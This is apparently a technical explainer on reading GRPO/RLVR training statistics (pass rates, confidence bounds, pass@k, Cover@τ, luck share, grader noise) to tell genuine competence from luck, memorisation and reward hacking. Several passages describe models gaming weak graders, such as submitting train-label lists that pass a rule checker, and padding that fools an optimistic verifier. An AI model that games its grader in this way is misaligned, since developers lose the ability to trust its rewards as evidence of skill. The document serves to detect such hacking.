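# Using training-time reward statistics to detect whether a policy has real competence

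## What a training run reports and what counts as competence

Reinforcement learning trains a model by letting it attempt tasks, scoring the attempts, and adjusting the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. The policy is the model viewed as a rule that gives probabilities to possible outputs. A rollout is one sampled attempt, from prompt to final answer, and its score is the reward. Developers of language models now use reinforcement learning heavily in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the final answer and assign the reward. This variant is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR.

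A rising reward curve is the usual sign that training works, but it is ambiguous because the reward is a proxy for a quality that the developer cares about and usually cannot measure directly. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines the proxy gap as $r^*(x,y) - \tilde r(x,y)$, the true quality of output $y$ on prompt $x$ minus its proxy reward. The paper notes that such a proxy can fail to distinguish a rigorous deduction from a guess with made-up reasoning. A policy can therefore earn high reward without being able to do the task. The practical question is how much of this ambiguity a developer can remove using numbers that the training program already records.

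### One training step

Many recent runs use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives the settings of a large GRPO run that trained a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero. At each step, the training program draws 32 questions and the policy writes 16 answers to each, for a total of 512 rollouts. The answers to one question form a group, and $G$ denotes the group's size. A rule-based grader scores every rollout. Part of the score depends on whether the answer matches the known solution (for mathematics) or passes a set of tests (for code). Another part depends on whether the output puts its reasoning and answer inside the required tags.

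The raw reward does not drive the update directly. For each rollout the program computes an advantage, which compares the rollout with the others in its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Suppose $G = 8$ and a right answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. If six rollouts are right, the mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right rollout has an advantage of +0.58 and each wrong one −1.73. If only two are right, each right rollout has an advantage of +1.73. Training therefore reinforces a rare success much more strongly than a common one, whether it came from insight or luck.

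The update raises the probability of the tokens (word fragments) in rollouts with positive advantage and lowers it for the rest. A clipping rule limits how far one update can move the policy, and an optional penalty keeps the policy close to a reference model. In the version of GRPO that scores only final answers, every token in a rollout receives the same advantage. If the reasoning contains a mistake but the answer is still correct, the update reinforces the mistake too.

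When all rewards in a group are equal, the formula divides zero by zero. Standard implementations then set the advantage to 0 (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026, *SCOPE-RL*), so the group contributes no reward-driven learning. With a right-or-wrong reward, this happens exactly when all the answers in the group are right or all are wrong.

GRPO uses groups to save computation. The older algorithm it adapts, proximal policy optimization, trains a second large network to estimate how much reward to expect, and GRPO replaces that network with the group's mean reward. As a side effect, every GRPO run produces repeated attempts at the same prompt, which can be used to measure repeatability without extra sampling.

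### What the log holds

Five quantities matter most for judging a run, and a developer can compute all of them from the rollouts and the policy's own probabilities.

- Mean reward is $\bar r = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i r_i$ over the $N$ rollouts in a batch. Within one group, and with a right-or-wrong reward, the mean estimates the pass rate $p$, the probability that a single rollout on that prompt earns the reward.
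- Within-group reward variance is $\frac{1}{G}\sum_i (r_i - \bar r_{\text{group}})^2$. For a right-or-wrong reward it equals $\hat p(1-\hat p)$, where $\hat p$ is the share of the group that succeeded. It peaks at 0.25 when half the group succeeds and falls to zero at either extreme.
- Agreement is the share of rollouts that give the group's most common final answer $a$, or $\max_a \frac{1}{G}\#\{i : a_i = a\}$. The formula makes no use of the correct answer, so a group that repeats one wrong answer eight times has an agreement of 1.
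- Policy entropy measures how spread out the policy's choices are. At each position it is $-\sum_v \pi(v)\log \pi(v)$, summed over possible next tokens $v$, and trainers usually average it over positions. It is 0 when one token is certain and 0.69 when two are equally likely.
- KL divergence measures how far the policy $\pi_\theta$ has moved from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the starting model. It is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over text that the policy itself writes.

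Logs do not always record these statistics under the expected names. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, the manual page for a widely used open-source training program, defines the metric `reward_std` as the standard deviation over the full batch. In the early-2025 version of Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, the same name meant the average standard deviation within groups. If a policy always solves half the prompts in a batch and never solves the other half, the full-batch figure is 0.5 and the within-group figure is 0. The current trainer separately logs the share of groups with zero variance. So does the trainer behind verl-omni's *Training Metrics*, which also records the mean within-group standard deviation and treats a zero-variance share that stays above about half as a sign of saturated reward or badly matched difficulty.

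KL divergence is often missing because Hugging Face's trainer logs it only when the KL penalty is on, and the penalty is off by default. When it is logged, the reader also needs to know which reference model it was measured against. DeepSeek replaced its reference with the latest policy every 400 steps, so a KL value from late in that run would measure the distance from a recent checkpoint, which could be small even if the policy had drifted far from its starting point. Agreement is not in Hugging Face's list of metrics, so a developer who wants it has to save the final answers and count how many match.

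DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reward gave equal weight to accuracy and format, so mean reward could rise just because the policy had learned to use the tags. Logging the two components separately distinguishes this from a gain in accuracy.

### Four explanations of a high reward

Suppose the log is reliable and the accuracy part of the reward is high. The desired explanation is skill, meaning that the policy solves the problem by a method that would also work on the next one.

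Lucky guessing is the cheapest alternative, and multiple-choice questions show it most clearly. A blind guess succeeds 25% of the time with four options and 10% with ten. Guo, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR*, write the probability of earning reward through flawed reasoning as

$$\Pr[\text{right option} \mid \text{flawed reasoning}] \times \Pr[\text{flawed reasoning}]$$

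and model the first factor as $(1-\lambda)s + \lambda/n$. Here $n$ is the number of options, $\lambda$ the weight of blind guessing, and $s$ the policy's systematic preference for the right option even when its reasoning is bad, for instance because the wrong options are obviously silly. The blind part scatters from sample to sample. The systematic part can repeat, so a policy that has learned to eliminate silly options may look far steadier than a guesser while knowing little more about the subject. Elimination of this kind belongs with exploits of a badly built test, and only the blind part counts as luck.

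A policy can also recall the answer. Before reinforcement learning begins, language models train on much of the internet, including published test questions. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reports that when Qwen2.5-Math-7B was given only the first 60% of each question in MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems, it accurately reconstructed the rest for more than half of them. It is hard to explain this unless the model had already been trained on the questions. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) found the same contamination pattern in Qwen3-8B but no memorisation effect in the Llama and OLMo models it tested.

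Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward by exploiting a flaw in it, without doing the intended task. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model sees descriptions of eastbound and westbound trains and has to write a rule that explains the difference, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". The grader checks only whether the rule labels the given trains correctly. Some models learned to submit a list of labels instead (train 0 is eastbound, train 1 is westbound), which passes the check. Learned graders have flaws as well. When DeepSeek trained against a model that scored helpfulness, reward rose while performance on Codeforces programming problems fell. DeepSeek did not use neural reward models for reasoning tasks because they are susceptible to hacking.

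A real run usually involves a mix of these explanations. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) tracked the probability that a rollout's reasoning is correct when its final answer is correct. The average rose steadily through training, which is good evidence that skill was growing, but a substantial fraction of responses still contained flawed reasoning. It is therefore useful to ask how much of a run's reward each explanation accounts for, and on which prompts.

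### Three tests of competence

As a working definition, a policy is competent if it succeeds repeatedly across samples, on new tasks of the same kind, and when a better grader scores its work. Each condition rules out a rival explanation for its success.

Repeated attempts at a prompt test whether a success was luck, and a GRPO run provides them by sampling a group of responses to each prompt. They do little to rule out memorisation or a reliable exploit, since both repeat just as well as a real solution.

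Testing a policy on new tasks helps show whether it has merely memorized its training tasks. The idea became prominent in reinforcement learning around 2018, when researchers still commonly trained and tested game-playing agents in the same environments. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) built separate training and test sets from CoinRun, a game with program-generated levels, and found that agents overfitted even to surprisingly large training sets. *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Munos and Bengio, 2018) also found that standard agents overfitted in various ways. Language models can overfit too. In *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (2026), standard GRPO earned clearly higher training reward than a variant that periodically reduces the weight update to its leading component, but the extra reward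 did not carry over to test performance.

The phrase "of the same kind" needs some care. Guo and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B separately on two-option questions and on ten-option versions of the same questions, then tested both resulting models on ten-option questions. The model trained on two options scored 52.4%, and the one trained on ten scored 58.6%. Part of that gap presumably reflects a habit tied to the number of options. Whether such a habit counts against competence depends on what the developer wants the policy for, and it is better for the developer to decide that before looking at the scores.

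Detecting reward hacking requires a better grader than the one used in training. Testing on new tasks with the training grader is not enough, because an exploit often transfers to them. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi et al., 2026) trained a model to explain the decisions of access-control rules by citing the facts behind them. The training grader checked whether the cited facts were sufficient but could not detect padding, so an exact grader scored the same outputs for comparison. On rule sets the model had never trained on, the training grader's final score was 0.940, which would have looked like success on its own, but the exact grader's score had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667.

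Sometimes a better grader only needs to check more of the answer. *Limits of Generalization in RLVR* (2025) trained models on two problems, scheduling activities and finding the longest increasing subsequence in a list of numbers. Final-answer accuracy improved on both, but the reasoning improved only on scheduling. On the subsequence problem, the gains came from superficial heuristics or formatting strategies, which a check of the final answer alone would miss.

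For the train puzzles, Helff and colleagues built their strict grader by renaming the trains. A rule about red cars still works after the renaming, but a list that mentions train 0 does not. They then trained two identical models, one with each grader. A gap between the two scores opened midway through training and kept widening under the weak grader, but stayed near zero under the strict one.

### Three policies with identical rewards

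The same puzzle shows how little we can learn about competence from final rewards. Three hypothetical policies each attempt it eight times. The solver compares the trains and works out the red-car rule. The reciter saw this puzzle with its solution before training and reproduces the rule from memory. The lister writes down the label of each train. The weak grader gives all three a reward of 1 on every rollout.

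| Policy | Mean reward | Reward variance | Agreement | Fresh puzzles, weak grader | Same puzzle, strict grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solver | 1 | 0 | 1 | passes | passes |
| Reciter | 1 | 0 | 1 | fails | passes |
| Lister | 1 | 0 | 1 | passes | fails |

The reward columns are identical, and agreement doesn't distinguish the policies if each one words its answer consistently. Entropy might differ between the three, but it doesn't have to. Only the last two columns separate the policies. Both are needed, because the reciter passes the strict grader when its memorised rule happens to be true, as it is here, and the lister passes on fresh puzzles by copying the labels, which are always there. Every advantage in these groups is also 0, so the reward on this puzzle no longer changes any of the policies, and something else would have to remove the lister's habit.

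Better logging alone would not fix this. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) proved in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that if the grader's verdicts are the only information about correctness in the complete training record, the record has the same distribution whether every accepted answer is correct or some are hacks. A person reading the lister's output would spot the trick immediately, but that person knows what the puzzle is for and so acts as a better grader.

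The proof shows that the log alone can't provide certainty, but it can still provide evidence, because a developer usually has some idea of how skill and its imitations tend to develop, and the three policies may have reached eight out of eight by different routes. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's accuracy on the hardest level of the MATH problems rose from about 0.55 to 0.90 over its run, after its accuracy on the easy levels had plateaued. A policy that discovers an exploit might instead jump from failure to full reward within a few steps, on easy and hard prompts alike. Some statistics may also move before the mean does. *RAGEN* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that reward standard deviation and entropy often became unstable before the reward of its game-playing agents fell. If all three policies share a final score, what more can a developer learn from how the statistics change over time, and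 from the statistics that do not depend on reward?

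## Telling repeatable success from lucky guesses

Lucky guessing is the easiest of the rival explanations to test, because a GRPO run already makes repeated attempts at each prompt. But it usually makes only 8 or 16, and groups that small leave a lot of room for chance. (Luck can also come from a random environment or a noisy grader, which is the next section's subject. Here the grader always gives the same output the same reward.)

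### Estimating a pass rate from eight rollouts

Suppose the policy has pass rate $p$ on some prompt. The rollouts in a group are independent draws from the same policy, so the chance of exactly $m$ successes in $n$ rollouts is

$$\Pr[m] = \binom{n}{m} p^m (1-p)^{n-m}$$

The simplest estimate of $p$ is $m/n$, which has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. With eight rollouts and $p = 0.5$, the standard error is about 0.18, so the number of successes is often one or two away from the expected four.

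When every rollout succeeds, the estimated standard error is 0, so it is useless as a measure of uncertainty. A better approach is to find the pass rates that could plausibly have produced the result. A policy with pass rate $p$ succeeds on all eight of eight rollouts with probability $p^8$, which falls to 5% at $p = 0.05^{1/8} \approx 0.69$. At 95% one-sided confidence, a perfect group of eight is therefore still compatible with a policy that fails about three times in ten.

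| Successes | Estimate $m/n$ | Lowest pass rate at 95% one-sided confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 6 of 8 | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| 7 of 8 | 0.88 | 0.53 |
| 8 of 8 | 1 | 0.69 |
| 16 of 16 | 1 | 0.83 |
| 59 of 59 | 1 | 0.95 |

Failures are just as ambiguous. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, calculate that a prompt with a 5% pass rate yields no successes in 66% of groups of eight attempts and in 19% of groups of 32. They avoid the extreme estimates of 0 and 1 by starting from a uniform prior over the pass rate $p$, which gives the posterior $\text{Beta}(m+1, n-m+1)$ after $m$ successes in $n$ attempts. Its mean is $(m+1)/(n+2)$, so for a group of eight the estimate is 0.9 if every attempt succeeds and 0.1 if none do. These estimates depend partly on the prior, so 0.1 is too high if most training prompts are nearly impossible for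 the policy.

### How far guessing can carry a policy

Researchers usually summarise repeated attempts with pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ rollouts is correct. For a single prompt,

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

and the score for a benchmark is the average over its prompts.

A blind guesser on four-option questions has $p = 0.25$. Its pass@16 is $1 - 0.75^{16} \approx 0.99$, so by this measure it solves nearly every question while knowing nothing. The picture changes completely if we ask for at least 7 right answers out of 8:

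$$8\,(0.25)^7(0.75) + (0.25)^8 \approx 0.0004$$

That is about 4 prompts in 10,000. With ten options, the guesser still has a pass@16 of 0.81, but its chance of getting 7 out of 8 right is below one in a million.

Blind guessing can therefore easily produce a high pass@k, but it is very unlikely to produce many near-perfect groups. Such groups are weaker evidence against guessing if the policy has a little knowledge, though. A policy that can rule out two of the four options and guesses between the others gets at least 7 out of 8 right on about 3.5% of prompts.

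Replacing multiple choice with numerical answers doesn't always prevent lucky guesses. In *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025), the test set for one group of probability problems had only 30 different answers, and an untrained model reached a pass@k of 1 when allowed 8,192 attempts. For a program that picked uniformly among the 30 values, 256 attempts would be enough to do the same.

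Estimating pass@k also takes some care. Given $n$ rollouts of which $c$ are correct, the standard estimator is

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

which is the fraction of all size-$k$ subsets that contain a correct rollout. With two successes in eight it puts pass@4 at 0.79, whereas plugging $\hat p = 0.25$ into the definition gives 0.68 and is too low on average. The estimator requires $n \ge k$, so a training group of eight cannot measure pass@256. Yuan and colleagues extrapolate anyway, and argue that one success in eight already puts pass@256 within $10^{-14}$ of 1. This seems overconfident: one success in eight is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a pass rate of 0.0064, which gives a pass@256 of only 0.81.

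### Calling a prompt solved after one good group

All of these probabilities apply only to a prompt the developer chose in advance, not to one found by searching the log for prompts that did well.

Suppose a blind guesser answers 7,500 four-option questions in each of 20 epochs, with eight rollouts per question per epoch. In any one epoch, it will get 7 or more rollouts right on about three questions. Over the whole run, about 57 questions will have reached that score at least once. If the developer marks a question as solved the first time this happens, the count of solved questions will rise steadily from about 3 to about 57, which looks like learning even though the guesser's underlying pass rate on every question is still 25%.

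Yuan and colleagues faced this effect when they tested whether training lets a model solve problems it previously could not. They took 265 held-out problems that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had failed in all 256 attempts, and retested them at six checkpoints during reinforcement learning. The trained model solved 134 of them at one or more checkpoints. At the last checkpoint it solved only 38, and only 3 of those at least five times.

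They judge such counts against the assumption that the pass rate did not change. Under that assumption, $c$ successes among the 512 attempts are equally likely to fall anywhere, so the chance that all of them land in the later 256 is $\binom{256}{c}/\binom{512}{c}$. This is 0.5 for one success and about 0.03 for five. Eleven problems reached five successes at some checkpoint, which is decent evidence that training made a few problems newly reachable. However, each problem had six chances to reach five successes, and because the base model scored zero on every problem selected, any change had to be upward.

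The remedy is to choose prompts with one set of rollouts and measure them with another. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (Yang, 2026) illustrates this with two problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. The base model solved each in 14 of 128 attempts. After reinforcement learning, the model solved one in 105 of 128 attempts and the other in none. Yang split the trained model's attempts into halves of 64 and found 53 and 52 successes on the first problem and none in either half on the second, so sampling noise can't explain the difference. During a GRPO run, the next epoch's group can serve as the second sample, though the policy will have changed in between.

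### Cover@τ

Dragoi and colleagues propose a score that requires repetition directly. Cover@τ is the fraction of problems on which at least a share $\tau$ of rollouts is correct. With $T$ problems and pass rates $p_i$,

$$G(\tau) = \frac{\#\{i : p_i \ge \tau\}}{T}$$

The four-option guesser has a Cover@0.2 of 1 and a Cover@0.8 of 0, so the threshold needs to sit well above the chance rate.

Two models can have the same pass@1 of 0.5 but differ in how reliably they solve each problem. Suppose model A solves each problem on half of its attempts, while model B always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest. As $k$ grows, A's pass@k approaches 1 and B's stays at 0.5, so pass@k favours A at every $k$ above 1. Cover@0.8 favours B, with 0.5 for B and 0 for A. If competence means success that repeats, B is the more competent model.

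The two measures are closely related, because pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ:

$$\text{pass@}k = \int_0^1 k(1-\tau)^{k-1}\, G(\tau)\, d\tau$$

At $k=1$ the weights are uniform, so pass@1 is the area under the Cover@τ curve. As $k$ grows, the weight moves toward $\tau = 0$. At $k = 256$, 95% of the weight lies below $\tau = 0.012$, so pass@256 depends almost entirely on whether the policy solves a problem about once in a hundred attempts.

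The choice of measure can change which training method looks best. Dragoi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on two kinds of algebra problem and tested it on a third kind, integration. Besides GRPO and proximal policy optimization (PPO), they tried KL-Cov, a method that restrains updates to the tokens most responsible for falling entropy. The scores are percentages:

| Method | pass@1 | Cover@0.2 | Cover@0.8 |
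|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 49.7 | 55.7 | 39.7 |
| GRPO | 59.7 | 66.0 | 48.7 |
| PPO | 57.9 | 60.0 | 55.7 |
| KL-Cov | 58.6 | 62.0 | 56.3 |

GRPO leads on pass@1 and Cover@0.2, but KL-Cov beats it by almost 8 points on Cover@0.8. Pass@k and Cover@$\tau$ differ even more on a harder split of the probability problems, where the base model beat all the trained models on pass@k at very large $k$, but its coverage dropped sharply once $\tau$ reached 0.025.

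A developer can compute Cover@τ from training groups, but small groups make the estimate noisy. With eight rollouts, a threshold of 0.8 requires at least 7 successes. A prompt with a true pass rate of 0.75 meets that threshold 37% of the time, and one with a pass rate of 0.9 misses it 19% of the time. Sampling more rollouts per prompt is worthwhile for a final evaluation.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

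Neither measure accounts for how the policy reached its answer. This became a central issue after Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared trained models with their base models in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. The trained models were better at $k=1$, but the base models overtook them on every benchmark as $k$ increased. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 points ahead at $k=128$. Yue and colleagues concluded that training makes a model find correct solutions more efficiently without giving it new ones. But many of the base models' extra successes may be flukes.

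*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* tests this second possibility with CoT-Pass@K. CoT, or chain of thought, is the reasoning written before the answer. CoT-Pass@K uses the same estimator as pass@k but counts a rollout as correct only if both its answer and its reasoning are right. There were too many solutions to check by hand, so an 8B model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, judged each one three times. The researchers then applied three separate voting rules, which accept the reasoning if any, most or all of the verdicts are favourable.

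On ordinary pass@k, Qwen2.5-32B caught up with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version of it trained with reinforcement learning, and sometimes moved ahead. On CoT-Pass@K, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems for every $K$ up to 1,024. The gap was larger on the 2025 problems, which appeared after the base model's training data ended.

The paper claims that base models often reach right answers by flawed reasoning. In one example, a problem about rhombuses whose corners lie on a hyperbola, the base model assumed that the rhombus was a square and misplaced the point where its diagonals cross, but still arrived at the correct answer of 480.

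The advantage was less apparent on the easier MATH-500 and AMC23 problems, which the base model could solve properly within a few tries, and there was no improvement on Minerva. The judge may also be unreliable. At large $K$, even rare wrongful acceptances add up. If a problem has 100 flawed solutions with the right answer and the judge wrongly accepts 2% of them, at least one gets through with probability 0.87. That error would mostly help the base model, so it can't explain the gap, but excessive strictness could. *FAPO* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that many small judge models flag too many errors, including trivial ones such as unsimplified fractions. If base models write untidier solutions, an overly strict judge would mark them down more, and asking the same judge three times would not remove the bias. The researchers checked its verdicts by hand on some of the hardest problems,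 which reduces this concern.

Others who read the solutions judged them more favorably. Deng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement*, inspected a random sample and found that valid reasoning supported most correct answers, particularly at larger $k$, though they give no counts. Yue and colleagues examined problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On the 2024 AIME, the figures were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6.

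These findings conflict less than they seem to. Ding and colleagues used a 32B judge and found flaws in 20–40% of correct rollouts across three models, so most were still sound. The findings do conflict on rare successes on hard problems, and six AIME problems are too few to settle whether those successes reflect sound reasoning. That probably depends on how easy the answers are to guess.

It is also unclear how quickly training removes flawed reasoning. The CoT-Pass@K study saw the sound share of correct answers rise steadily, while Ding and colleagues saw the flawed share stay near 30% as accuracy improved, using a different model and judge. A simple calculation from the first study suggests how both could happen. Let sound reasoning lead to the right answer with probability $\alpha$ and flawed reasoning with probability $\beta$, and let $p_c$ be the current share of sound reasoning. For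 large groups, the expected advantage of a sound rollout is

$$\frac{(1-p_c)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of reward in the group. Training on final answers therefore favours sound reasoning whenever $\alpha > \beta$. But if a shortcut works nearly every time, $\beta$ is close to $\alpha$ and the preference almost disappears.

Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Local Coherence or Global Validity?* that training can also improve the local coherence of written reasoning without producing a valid proof. They call a trace coherent if a judge finds no errors in the individual steps, and valid if the argument as a whole is logically sound. They trained the small model Qwen-2.5-0.5B with GRPO on GSM8K and had GPT-4o label the errors. On problems that only the trained model got right, about 85% of its solutions were coherent. On problems that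 the model got right both before and after training, the figure was 96%.

This is a useful warning, but the experiment is weak evidence for how often the problem occurs. It did not measure validity, and GPT-4o's labels were only 57.8% accurate on human-labelled examples. The base model was also bound to score 0% on the first group of problems, because only solutions with a correct answer could count as coherent.

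### When training loses rare solutions

Flawed reasoning may explain part of the base model's lead at large $k$, but training can also stop a model from finding correct solutions. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) attributes the falling scores to polarisation, in which training makes success nearly certain on some problems and less likely on others. Suppose a model solves each of two problems 30% of the time, and training changes these rates to 90% and 0%. Average pass@1 rises from 0.30 to 0.45, while average pass@16 falls from nearly 1 to 0.50.

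*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, 2026) calls this pass@k inversion and traces it to problems that the base model solves rarely, roughly between 0.2% and 10% of the time. If the pass rate is 1%, a group of eight rollouts contains no correct one 92% of the time. Every advantage is then zero, so nothing reinforces the rare solution. Updates on other prompts still change the shared weights, and the policy may lose the solution before sampling it often enough to learn from it.

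In Zhou's experiments, GRPO raised Qwen2.5-7B's pass@1 on the Omni-MATH problems from 10.2% to 25.1%, while pass@256 fell from 69.1% to 68.3%. That overall drop is about the size of the variation between training runs, but on the rarely solved problems pass@256 fell 39 points. Zhou counts 654 of these problems as lost, though the exact number is doubtful because another table in the paper lists only 201 losses across all problems. Keeping the policy close to the base model on prompts that the base model failed in all eight attempts raised pass@256 to 73.0% and also improved pass@1, which supports the explanation.

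Yang is more sceptical about published inversions. Estimates of pass@k at neighbouring values of $k$ reuse the same rollouts, so separate error bars at each $k$ cannot establish that two curves cross. Yang tested the whole difference curve at once for nine public models. Only one showed a statistically supported crossing, and none did after correction for multiple tests.

Limits on answer length can also mislead. With a limit of about 8,000 tokens, one base model hit the limit on 31% of its attempts and its trained version on only 12%, and no crossing appeared. A supported crossing appeared when Yang raised the limit to 32,000 tokens.

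Inversion does seem to occur in some cases. On 1,060 fresh competition problems with the longer limit, two trained 1.5B models fell behind their base model between about 10 and 60 attempts, while two 7B models showed no supported loss. The whole deficit came from 2–3% of the problems that the base model had solved, on which the trained model consistently gave the same wrong answer.

*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) proves that, as k increases, the base model's pass@k eventually overtakes that of any trained model with a higher pass@1. The proof assumes that training lowers the pass rate on some prompt and that this drop extends to the prompt that is hardest for the model. If the drop does not extend to the hardest prompt, the pass@k curves need not cross.

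The timing of the losses may matter more for judging a run than the crossing itself. In Yuan and colleagues' average over two difficult benchmarks, pass@1 rose only from 37.3% to 37.7% between epochs 5 and 20, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. A run can therefore keep losing rare solutions long after pass@1 has levelled off. To detect this, Yang recommends adding prompts before adding rollouts. With the same total of about a million rollouts, 4,000 prompts with 128 rollouts each gave an 88% chance of detecting one model's loss, compared with 49% for 1,000 prompts with 512 each.

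### Which tests of competence these measures address

A solution that appears once in a hundred attempts was never repeatable, so losing it does not count against a policy on repeatability, the first test of competence. The loss matters to a developer who plans to sample many answers and have a program pick out the correct one. Pass@k at large $k$ is the right measure for that developer, but it measures repeatability poorly. A pass rate with its confidence bound, or Cover@τ with a high threshold, measures repeatability directly.

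Neither metric addresses the second test unless the developer computes it on fresh tasks, as Dragoi and colleagues did with their integration problems. They also don't address the third, because any flaws in the grader affect them too. On the train puzzle, the solver, the reciter and the lister would all have a Cover@0.8 of 1.

CoT-Pass@K partly meets the third test because its grader checks the reasoning, which is stricter than checking only the answer. It would probably catch the lister. The reciter could still pass by reproducing a sound solution from memory. In the study that introduced the measure, it was unclear whether the base model had solved the MATH-500 problems or remembered them.

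## Splitting reward variance into luck, sampling and uncertainty

The previous section assumed that the same output always earns the same reward. That holds for a maths answer checked by a program, but not for an agent that works through outside services. Such an agent can do everything right and fail because a service was down, or act carelessly and still pass. Its pass rate then mixes the policy's reliability with that of its environment.

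### The luck share

Sakib (2026), in *Luck Is Not Skill*, separates these with a standard result, the law of total variance. Let $\omega$ be everything random outside the policy during an episode, such as which calls fail and whether the grader errs. Sakib calls this the schedule. Let $\xi$ be the policy's own sampling. The reward $R$ depends on both, and its variance on a given prompt splits exactly:

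$$\text{Var}(R) = \underbrace{\text{Var}_\omega\big(\mathbb{E}_\xi[R \mid \omega]\big)}_{\sigma^2_{\text{env}}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\omega\big(\text{Var}_\xi[R \mid \omega]\big)}_{\sigma^2_{\text{pol}}}$$

To get the environment part, $\sigma^2_{\text{env}}$, fix a schedule, average the reward over the policy's samples, and measure how much that average changes from schedule to schedule. The sampling part, $\sigma^2_{\text{pol}}$, is the variance among samples that share a schedule, averaged over schedules. The luck share is the environment's fraction of the total:

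$$\lambda = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{env}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{env}} + \sigma^2_{\text{pol}}}$$

Suppose a policy succeeds 80% of the time on half the schedules and 20% of the time on the other half. Its overall pass rate is 0.5 and the total variance is 0.25. Each schedule's pass rate differs from the overall rate by 0.3, so $\sigma^2_{\text{env}} = 0.3^2 = 0.09$. The variance under any one schedule is $0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.16$. The luck share is therefore $0.09 / 0.25 = 0.36$.

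An ordinary training log does not allow this calculation, because each rollout gets its own schedule and the reward doesn't reveal what caused it. The developer has to replay each schedule several times. Sakib runs 8 schedules with 8 policy samples each, which gives a table of 64 rewards per task. Imagine that the number of successes under the eight schedules is 8, 8, 7, 6, 4, 4, 2 and 1. The estimate then goes as follows:

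1. The overall success rate is 40/64 = 0.625.
2. The between-schedule mean square is 8 times the sum of squared distances between each schedule's success rate and 0.625, divided by 7. This is 8 × 0.781 / 7 = 0.893.
3. The within-schedule mean square is the sum of squared deviations of rewards from their own schedule's average, divided by 8 × 7 = 56. This is 8.75 / 56 = 0.156, and it estimates $\sigma^2_{\text{pol}}$.
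4. The environment part is (0.893 − 0.156) / 8 = 0.092.
5. The luck share is 0.092 / (0.092 + 0.156) = 0.37.

The subtraction in step 4 is necessary because averages of only eight samples vary even when the schedule makes no difference. Without it, some of the policy's own randomness would count as environmental luck. When the subtraction gives a negative number, Sakib sets the environment part to zero, so the estimated luck share averages about 0.03 when the true value is zero.

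Sakib averages the luck share over 16 tasks, so one measurement takes 1,024 rollouts, about as many as five of the study's training steps use. The measurement also requires an environment whose random events the developer can replay, which rules out most live services.

### Why the remainder is not skill

Sakib warns against treating $1-\lambda$ as the share of variance due to skill, because the sampling part includes interactions between the policy and the environment. Suppose a call fails and the policy retries it half of the time. The resulting variance counts as policy sampling, although it would not arise if the call succeeded.

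Lucky guesses also count as sampling variance. If a policy guesses blindly on multiple-choice questions and the grader is reliable, its luck share is 0 because nothing outside the policy varies. "Luck" therefore has a narrower meaning here than in the previous section, and a low luck share is not evidence against guessing.

Skill shows up mainly in the average reward. A policy that always succeeds has no reward variance to split, and the same is true of one that always fails.

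### Noisy graders

Graders add luck of their own. Suppose a grader wrongly fails each correct rollout with probability $q$, independently, and never passes a wrong one. In a group of $G$ correct rollouts, the rewards are all equal only if the grader fails none of them or all of them. The probability that the group shows some variance is therefore

$$1 - (1-q)^G - q^G$$

For groups of $G = 8$, the probability of false variance is 0.15 at a flip rate of 2%, 0.34 at 5% and 0.57 at 10%. The probability rises with group size, reaching 0.56 for a group of 16 at a 5% flip rate.

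A group of eight correct rollouts should produce no update. If the grader wrongly fails one of them, that rollout gets an advantage of −2.47 and the others get +0.35 (using the sample standard deviation, as Sakib does), so the update pushes the policy away from a correct solution. Grader errors also make the log harder to interpret. With $q = 0.1$, a policy that always solves a prompt shows a pass rate of 0.9 and a reward variance of 0.09, the same as a correctly graded policy that fails one time in ten.

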